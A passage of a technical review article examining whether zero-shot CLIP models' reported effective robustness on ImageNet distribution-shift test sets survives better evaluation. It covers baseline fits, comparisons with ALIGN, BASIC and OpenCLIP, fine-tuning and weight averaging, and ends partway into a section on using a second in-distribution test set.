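# The effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP models: the reported gains and whether better evaluation removes them

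## CLIP, the ImageNet test sets and the measure of effective robustness

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. CLIP learned from web images and the text that accompanied them, and it can sort pictures into categories that nobody specified during training. It also loses much less accuracy than conventional classifiers when the test images change from ordinary photographs to, for example, sketches or household objects at odd angles.

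Researchers usually express this advantage as effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the changed images beyond what its accuracy on the ordinary ones predicts. CLIP's effective robustness is large, but researchers disagree about what that means. CLIP may really be more robust, or the gain may come from measuring every model against the same photographs or from training CLIP on pictures much like those in the tests. To judge between these explanations, we need to know how CLIP works, where the test images came from and exactly what the measure computes.

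### Training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To collect the pairs, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and all the entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English. ImageNet, the standard benchmark in this field, takes its categories from WordNet, so the search covered the names of ImageNet's classes, although they did not train CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images.

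The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. N of these N² similarities belong to true pairs and the rest to false ones. The loss function penalises low probability on the correct text for each image, out of the N texts, and on the correct image for each text, out of the N images. Training therefore makes the vectors of matching images and texts more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar, which is why the task is called "contrastive". Radford and colleagues had first trained a model to predict the words of each caption. A model that predicted the words without their order learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as efficiently, and switching to the contrastive task made learning another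 four times as efficient.

CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the model assigns the image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's own. A supervised ImageNet model also compares the image's features with one vector per class, but it learns those vectors, along with the rest of its weights, from 1.28 million labelled images instead of computing them from text.

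CLIP's accuracy depends partly on how the class names are worded. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them if it receives only the word "crane". The sentence template alone added 1.3 points to CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and averaging over 80 different templates added 3.5 more. The best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on the full labelled set.

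Intuitively, a zero-shot model should be robust because it has never trained on ImageNet and so cannot have learned patterns that hold only there. Radford and colleagues make this argument but caution that the model can still exploit any misleading pattern that its own training data share with the test images. For example, people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, both in ImageNet and elsewhere on the web, so a zero-shot model could also learn to tell them apart by the background.

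### ImageNet and its five variants

The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a training set, and a validation set of 50,000 photographs that researchers use as a test set. For a model trained on ImageNet, this test set is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has some or all of the same classes, but its images differ in origin, style or setting. Five OOD test sets recur in the CLIP literature. All five represent natural distribution shifts, meaning that the differences come from how people make or collect real images, not from computed noise or deliberate attacks.

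ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that showed the target class. They then sampled ten images per class so that the share of workers who selected each image matched the shares for the original validation images. Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the images were sampled. On a version made of the images that workers selected most often, the same models did about 2 points better than on the original. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports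 that Engstrom and colleagues later found statistical bias in the construction of ImageNetV2 and estimated that the corrected drop would be only 3.6 points.

ImageNet-R differs much more from the original ImageNet. The "R" stands for renditions: drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys, embroidery and other non-photographic versions of an object. ImageNet's annotators were instructed "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected what that instruction excluded. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had Mechanical Turk workers pick out the true examples, and then had graduate students check the labels by hand. The set has 30,000 images in 200 classes, which were chosen partly so that errors would be glaring. A ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ImageNet photographs of those classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

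ImageNet-Sketch came a year earlier. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test whether a network recognises an object's overall structure or relies on local colour and texture, which a sketch mostly removes. The set covers all 1,000 classes and matches the validation set in size. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes its content as a subset of ImageNet-R's. The two sets also share some images, because ImageNet-R's creators reused line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch after removing mirrored duplicates and some faulty images. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two independent sets.

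In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues describe a test set of photographs with controls, an idea borrowed from experimental science. They randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint so that a model could not succeed through trivial correlations. According to the ObjectNet entry in Codesota's online catalogue of benchmarks, crowdsourced contributors supplied roughly 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which about 113 overlap with ImageNet. The abstract reports that performance fell by 40 to 45% relative to other benchmarks.

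ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its images were chosen to be difficult for a particular model, ResNet-50. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and tested two ResNet-50 classifiers on them. They deleted an image if either network recognised the object in any of ten crops or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then capped the number of times any one confusion could appear and chose the final images by hand. For dragonflies, the networks' filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the cap reduced these to 1,452, and manual selection left 80. They estimate that people correctly label about 90% of the 7,500 images in the finished set, while a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, correctly labels around 2%.

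This filtering distorts comparisons between models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and shows a "knee" at the level of a ResNet-50. Weaker models score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the knee, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is hardest for networks that make the same mistakes as a ResNet-50, so a model with different mistakes can do better on it without being more robust in general. CLIP could well have this advantage, since its training data and training task are different. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) leaves ImageNet-A out of its comparisons because it behaves differently.

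### Accuracy on the line

The lower scores on the new images surprised few people, but their regularity was less expected. Recht and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by multiplying its original accuracy by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2 points, so a model at 80% should score about 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Because the slope exceeds 1, the newer, more accurate models lost slightly less than the older ones, which counts against the suspicion that a decade of tuning on one test set had inflated their scores.

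Stretching the accuracy scale at both ends improves the fit. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale has to fail somewhere. The logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, does nearly the same.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise. In this model, each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Eliminating s from the expressions for two test sets gives the second accuracy as a linear function of the first. If the new images are harder by a constant amount but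 equally varied, the slope is 1 and the line shifts down. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that the same skill value applies to a classifier on both test sets, so it cannot describe a classifier that is good at photographs and exceptionally good at sketches.

Taori and colleagues extended the observation to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among standard models, a straight line on the logit scale explained practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, on tasks that ranged from small images of everyday objects to satellite photographs. Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of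 training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Across 1,060 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of it, with an R² of 0.997.

The linear trend does not always hold. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance in a two-class task, to 95%. The trend also failed on one version of a wildlife-camera task and on CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise, where R² fell to 0.44. Miller and colleagues partly restored the trend in the noise case by giving the noise the same covariance as the images, which raised R² to 0.93. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together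 with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative, so that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

Miller and colleagues also prove a small theorem about when classifiers' accuracies before and after a distribution shift should fall on a line. The theorem models two classes as round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, pushes them apart by β along a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is the component of μ along the classifier's direction, divided by the spread. After the shift, it equals α/γ times the old value plus an error term that depends on how closely the classifier's direction aligns with Δ. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so the error shrinks in proportion to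 1/√d and all the classifiers end up close to one line with slope α/γ.

The proof requires that the classifier not depend on Δ, and extra training data can violate that condition. If the extra data contain information about the shift, the classifier may lie above the line. A web dataset that includes sketches seems to provide such information for a test on sketches.

A model can also rise above the line without training on captions. Miller and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, which is possible because ImageNet's classes cover CIFAR-10's ten. The classifiers were above the line of the CIFAR-trained models and closer to equal accuracy on the original and re-collected test sets. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the line, so in this comparison the larger departure came from models trained on conventional labels. Like the CLIP models,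 these classifiers had not been trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for the horizontal axis.

### Effective robustness as a residual

If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy this well, a higher OOD score by itself says little about robustness, since it may only reflect a better classifier. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed to subtract the prediction. They fit the line to standard models only, those with no training data beyond ImageNet and no special technique for robustness. Where the OOD set has fewer classes than ImageNet, they compute ID accuracy on the same subset. With x for ID accuracy, the baseline fit is

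β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where w is the slope, b is the intercept and expit is the inverse of logit, which turns the result back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the residual:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

Shi and colleagues call this single-ID effective robustness, to set it apart from their own version with more than one ID test set.

This example uses invented parameters, w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with 75% ID accuracy has a logit of ln 3, or 1.099. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.499, which expit converts to a predicted OOD accuracy of 62.2%. If the model actually scores 70% on the OOD set, its effective robustness is about 7.8 points.

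Effective robustness is expressed in percentage points, but the line is fitted on the logit scale, so the same departure from the line gives fewer points when the predicted accuracy is close to 100%. A departure that adds 7.8 points to a prediction of 62.2% would add only 1.4 points to a prediction of 95%. The result also depends as much on the models used to fit the line as on the model being tested. A value of zero means that the model is as accurate on the shifted test set as a standard ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be.

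Before CLIP, few models had positive effective robustness, and the gains were mostly small. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found gains of at most about 2 points among high-accuracy models, and the models that achieved them had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. More data did not guarantee a gain, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23. Shrinking ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, some models trained on extra data gained far more, up to 29.1 points, but that data came from sources such as a billion Instagram pictures. Taori and colleagues warned that such collections may contain renditions, which ImageNet excludes, and the same concern applies to CLIP.

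### Raw accuracy, raw drop and a model that guesses

Two simpler alternatives to effective robustness, raw OOD accuracy and the drop in accuracy from the standard test to the shifted one, can rank models differently. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but the first has a smaller drop, 5 points against 14. The illustrative line above predicts OOD accuracies of 68.7% and 83.2%, so the first model has about 6 points of effective robustness and the second about −7.

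In this example, effective robustness and the raw drop lead to the same conclusion, but they are different quantities. Models exactly on the illustrative line lose 14.6 points at 50% ID accuracy, 12.8 at 75% and 6.8 at 90%. The drop should therefore shrink for any model that simply becomes more accurate, and effective robustness rightly doesn't count this as a gain.

Effective robustness can rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a model on the line, with 75% ID accuracy and 62.2% OOD accuracy, ignores the picture and guesses on a random half of the images. With 1,000 classes the guesses are almost never right, so both scores halve, to about 37.5% and 31.1%. The line predicts only 24.8% OOD accuracy for a model with 37.5% ID accuracy, so the model appears to have gained about 6 points of effective robustness by guessing.

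This happens because of the baseline's shape. With w = 1, the fit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.6, or 0.55. At high accuracy this has a mild effect, and the predicted OOD score at an ID score of 75% is still 83% of the ID score. At low accuracy, odds and accuracy are nearly equal, so the predicted ratio falls towards 55%. Guessing cuts both scores by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at 83%, but the baseline predicts a much lower ratio at the model's new ID score. The raw drop is also misleading, since it shrinks from 12.8 points to 6.4. Only the raw OOD accuracy, which has halved, shows that the model has become worse.

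Taori and colleagues recognised this general danger and added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a modified model minus that of the original model. For the guesser it is −31.1 points. Real models show a milder form of the pattern. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny malicious changes to its input, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed a ResNet-50's accuracy gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points but also lowered its accuracy on the renditions.

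Relative robustness has no obvious baseline for a zero-shot model, because there is no unmodified version to compare it with. A zero-shot model could still show the guessing effect. If a badly chosen class name, such as "crane" with no further description, makes the model miss nearly every image of that class, it will miss both photographs and sketches. When both test sets have the same mix of classes, these failures scale the two accuracies down together, as guessing does, and part of the model's apparent robustness would then come from its poor labels.

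## Comparing released models: the reported gains

Radford and colleagues' main evidence for CLIP's robustness is a comparison of two models that each correctly classify 76.2% of ImageNet's test images. One is their best zero-shot CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The other is a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labels. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. The differences were far larger on the other four variants: 60.2% against 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, 72.3% against 32.6% on ObjectNet, 88.9% against 37.7% on ImageNet-R, and 77.1% against 2.7% on ImageNet-A.

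CLIP's average lead is 41.2 points, or 32.9 without ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A inflates the average because its photographs were filtered with ResNet-50 classifiers, and a ResNet-101 probably makes many of the same mistakes. Even the smallest gain, 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, was unusual at the time, since Taori and colleagues had found no high-accuracy model more than about 2 points above the line on that test.

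Radford and colleagues report that CLIP reduces the "robustness gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy under shift, by up to 75%. They averaged over seven test sets, the five variants plus two sets of video frames called YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, and computed ImageNet accuracy on the matching subsets of classes. Matching the classes matters because some of the variants cover only the easier ones. Even a ResNet-50 scores above 90% on photographs of ImageNet-R's classes, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R does not mean that it recognises drawings better than photographs. A cruder calculation, which uses only the five variants and does not match the classes, gives a reduction of 94%, because CLIP's mean score on the variants is 73.7%, 2.5 points below its ImageNet score, while the ResNet-101's mean is 43.7 points below its own.

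CLIP also lets its user rewrite the class names for each test set, which an ordinary classifier does not. The two video sets have broader classes than ImageNet. To score an ImageNet classifier on the "person" class of YouTube-BB, Taori and colleagues had to pool its predictions for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, whereas a CLIP user can write "person". Tailored names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it from the video sets (26.9 points on YouTube-BB and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid). Of the five variants, only ObjectNet benefited, and its score of 72.3% already includes the 2.3-point gain. Tailoring the names therefore accounts for very little of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101.

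### ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP

Other groups soon trained similar models on different data. Google's ALIGN learned from 1.7 billion image-text pairs and matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) then introduced BASIC, a larger Google model trained on 6.6 billion pairs, in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*. They plotted ALIGN, CLIP and BASIC alongside 200 of the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had collected, and the zero-shot models were all well above the others.

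BASIC learned from class labels as well as captions. About 5 billion of its training pairs came from JFT, an internal Google collection of labelled images, and Pham and colleagues turned the labels into captions by joining the class names with "and". They also trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on JFT before the contrastive stage. BASIC's robustness is therefore evidence that very large and varied training data helps, but weak evidence that captions in particular do. To keep test images out of the training data, Pham and colleagues removed every training image above a threshold of structural similarity to any test image. This removes copies of test images but leaves in other drawings of the same kinds of object.

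OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP's training code. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used it in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* to train models on up to 2 billion image-caption pairs from LAION, a public dataset collected from the web. Their largest fully trained model, ViT-H/14, reached 78.0% on ImageNet. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, announced in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* that a larger model, ViT-G/14, reached 80.1%.

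Converting such scores into effective robustness requires a baseline fit. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used Taori and colleagues' ImageNet models to fit a line that predicts the average over the five variants from ImageNet accuracy. In logits, the line has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model with 76.2% on ImageNet has a logit of 1.164, so the line gives 0.76 × 1.164 − 1.49 = −0.605, or a predicted average of 35.3%. The table applies this line to the published scores. Values are in per cent, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

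| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean of five | Predicted mean | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 2.7 | 32.5 | 35.3 | −3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 35.3 | 38 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 70.1 | 92.2 | 64.8 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 35.5 | 40 |
| BASIC-L | 85.7 | 80.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 46.8 | 37 |
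| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 78.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 71.1 | 37.1 | 34 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 80.1 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 39.4 | 36 |

The gains clearly replicate across three organisations, which used different collections of web data and obtained models 34 to 40 points above the ImageNet line. BASIC is more accurate than CLIP by almost 10 points on ImageNet and about 10 points on the variants, so its effective robustness is nearly the same. Pham and colleagues use a curve through the zero-shot models to predict that a model with about 91% accuracy on ImageNet would be equally accurate under shift, but this extrapolates from a handful of models.

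Scores on individual test sets vary more than the averages. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 beats CLIP by 6.4 points on sketches and trails it by 17.9 on ImageNet-A. Leaving out ImageNet-A reverses the order of the two models' averages, to 74.1% for ViT-H/14 and 72.9% for CLIP. Part of the difference may come from image resolution, since LAION tested its models at 224 pixels and this CLIP model takes 336-pixel images.

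Cherti and colleagues also compared how the two families improve with scale by fitting power laws of the form E = βC^α, where E is the error rate and C is the total training compute. On the shifted test sets, α was −0.24 for OpenAI's models and −0.13 for OpenCLIP's, so ten times the compute would remove about 42% of the errors in OpenAI's series but only 26% in OpenCLIP's. On ImageNet itself the exponents were closer, at −0.16 and −0.11. The two families share their architectures, and changing the batch size changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the difference. OpenCLIP improved faster at retrieving images from captions and captions from images, so the LAION data are not worse for every task. The estimate for OpenAI is rough, however, because it is based on three models.

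The survey by Crabbé and colleagues also includes smaller models and datasets. They tested 16 CLIP encoders trained on six collections of web data and found positive effective robustness in nearly all of them, but the amount varied with the data. A ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, scored 32% on ImageNet and averaged 18% on the variants, about 7 points above the line. The same network trained on CC-12M, which has 12 million captioned images from the wider web, scored 36% on ImageNet and averaged 27% on the variants, about 14 points above the line. When trained on OpenAI's data, it was about 20 points above. Among the larger ViT-L/14 models, the one trained on OpenAI's data averaged 72% on the variants and the one trained on two billion LAION pairs averaged 66%, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal, at 75% and 74%.

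CLIP training did not improve effective robustness when the images came from ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues included three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with their original text from the web. These models scored 25 to 28% on ImageNet and 9 to 10% on the variants, almost exactly what the line predicts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), which introduced the dataset, also places them on roughly the same trend as classifiers trained on the same photographs.

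None of these surveys includes the image-text models of 2025, such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, or DINOv3, which learns from images without text. Raw effective robustness scores for such models need careful interpretation because the maximum possible score falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. A model with 90% on ImageNet has a predicted average of 54.5%, so its effective robustness cannot exceed 45.5 points, while a model with 76.2% could reach 64.7. A more accurate model can therefore have lower effective robustness than CLIP because its maximum is lower. A model trained without text usually needs a classifier fitted to labelled images before it can name ImageNet's classes, so the fair comparison is with a CLIP model fitted to the same labels. Fitting changes CLIP's results considerably.

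### Fitting a robust model to ImageNet

In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI suggests that ordinary classifiers "cheat" on benchmarks by optimizing only for them. To test this idea, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, roughly the field's gain over three years, to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly.

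The average combines a 5.8-point accuracy gain on ImageNetV2, whose images most resemble ImageNet's, with losses on the other four variants. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and barely changed on the video sets. Since the encoder stayed the same, these losses came entirely from replacing the class vectors that CLIP had computed from text with vectors chosen to suit ImageNet's photographs.

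With only 16 labelled images per class, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was still less robust. With more examples, its robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models shrank further.

Pham and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They continued BASIC's contrastive training on 1, 10, 20 or 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, with the class names as captions, so a change of classifier type cannot explain the outcome. Models trained on more ImageNet data were more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on the shifted test sets other than ImageNetV2. In the most extreme case, accuracy rose 3 points on ImageNet and fell 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. Simple overfitting to a small sample would not explain this pattern, because more data should then have helped. They present the result as a correlation and do not claim to have shown that ImageNet's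 labels cause the loss.

Models trained without captions also lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets that Google trained on labelled images. They fine-tuned these models, meaning they continued training them on the labelled data of a new task, and measured effective robustness after every pass through that data. It rose at first, peaked midway and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and Andreassen and colleagues say in the 2022 journal version that the outcome depends on the shift. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

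Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT model trained on JFT without fine-tuning it, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that only captions or contrastive training can produce such a gain, and they conclude that the absence of fine-tuning matters a great deal. However, CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2 is small, and we can't infer from this result whether the BiT model could match CLIP on sketches. Imperfect matching of the classes may also have raised the BiT model's effective robustness, as badly chosen class names can for CLIP.

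Effective robustness can fall during fine-tuning even when accuracy rises. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 64.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 74.6% for CLIP with the fitted classifier. The actual scores were 70.1% and 75.9%, so effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3 while the model became more accurate on both test sets. Similarly, fine-tuning the ResNet-50 trained on Flickr captions in Crabbé and colleagues' survey raised its average accuracy on the variants from 18% to 30%, but its ImageNet accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, so its effective robustness dropped from about 7 points to about 1. Both models improved for users, whereas on renditions and sketches in Radford and colleagues' experiment, CLIP with the fitted classifier made more mistakes than zero-shot CLIP.

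Researchers also disagree about how much of the benefit remains after full supervision. Radford and colleagues describe it as almost entirely gone, while Crabbé and colleagues find that it typically halves and remains significant for almost all the training sets. They differ partly because they use different baselines. Radford and colleagues compare the fitted CLIP models with the best earlier ImageNet models, which were already above the line, and find similar effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues measure from the line itself and average over the five variants, leaving out the video sets. By their measure, fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowers effective robustness from about 38 points to 21, still far more than a standard ImageNet model has.

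### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep more of CLIP's robustness. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning), starts with ordinary fine-tuning. It then averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

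where θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights and α for a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the original.

When fine-tuning changes only the final linear classifier, averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, because the outputs are linear in those weights. Averaging works well because the models make different mistakes. Where their predictions differed, the averaged classifier agreed more often with the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and with the zero-shot model on every variant except ImageNetV2. The zero-shot model also had a larger margin between its two highest-scoring classes under distribution shift, so it had more influence on the average where it was more accurate.

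This identity doesn't hold when all the layers have changed, and averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless network. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. They connect this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but the reason is still unknown.

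The next table gives their results for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, with effective robustness again computed from Crabbé and colleagues' line.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five variants (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 38 |
| New linear classifier | 85.2 | 72.6 | 27 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 21 |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 28 |

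Averaging more than reverses the loss of accuracy under shift and adds 0.6 points on ImageNet. Effective robustness recovers only partly, from 21 points to 28, because accuracy under shift on the line is much higher for a model with 86.8% on ImageNet than for one with 76.6%. The averaged model is the better one to use, since it is more accurate both on ImageNet and on average under shift. But the zero-shot model still has higher effective robustness, the measure on which CLIP's reputation rests.

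WiSE-FT also makes the outcome depend less on training settings. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart gave accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points, a loss that someone tuning on ImageNet alone would not notice. On six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, averaging added 1.7 to 23.2 points to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. It also helped BASIC, ALIGN and a vision transformer trained on JFT's labels, so the benefit is not limited to models trained on captions.

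Changing fewer weights does not always keep more accuracy under shift, although the new linear classifier in the table did keep more than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies across image domains such as photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Training only a linear classifier gave the lowest average accuracy on domains other than the training one, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. These are raw accuracies, not corrected for accuracy on the training domain.

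### Differences between the models

The ResNet-101 and the CLIP model in the original comparison have the same ImageNet accuracy, but they differ in architecture and training. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, from a different source, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive objective instead of classification. Any of these differences could have produced the gain, and Radford and colleagues say that their results do not show that supervised training on ImageNet causes the lack of robustness.

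Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Crabbé and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's labels, and it scored 80% on ImageNet and averaged 41% on the variants. OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture averaged 60% on the variants, despite scoring only 68% on ImageNet. The results for ImageNet-Captions suggest that the training objective alone is not enough to produce the gains either. Comparing released models cannot separate the effects of dataset size, variety and image style, because the web datasets differ from ImageNet in all three and no two public models differ in only one.

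Radford and colleagues also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while designing CLIP, so its development was not as independent of the benchmarks as the term "zero-shot" suggests. These checks probably matter less than the content of the training data, since they can influence only a limited number of design choices.

One of CLIP's failures suggests how much the content of its training data matters. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, but it correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a test set on which logistic regression applied directly to the pixels does better. OpenAI searched the training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. BASIC, whose training data also contained few handwritten digits, scored 40.3%. OpenAI's announcement says that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data do not cover.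 High scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch could therefore mean that CLIP copes with unfamiliar styles, or that it had already seen a great many drawings. OpenAI checked for copies of test images, but it never released the 400 million image-text pairs, so outside researchers cannot count the drawings in them.

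## Controlling for a second in-distribution test set

All the effective robustness figures so far start from accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet is in-distribution for a classifier trained on it but slightly out of distribution for a CLIP model trained on web images, so the CLIP model's ImageNet score may understate its general recognition ability. The baseline fit would then predict too low an OOD accuracy for the CLIP model, and the model would exceed that prediction for reasons unrelated to robustness. Shi and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second ID test set, drawn from the web data. When the baseline included both test sets, the average effective robustness of their CLIP models fell almost to zero.

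They trained 13 CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, and compared them with 36 models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet group included some CLIP models, trained with captions of the form "A photo of a {class name}", so the groups differed in training data but not always in training method. Within each group, accuracy on ImageNetV2 followed a straight line on the logit scale. When plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line was higher except at very low accuracies. When plotted against accuracy on a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. By the same reasoning, the first plot would suggest that YFCC training makes a model robust, and the second that ImageNet training does.

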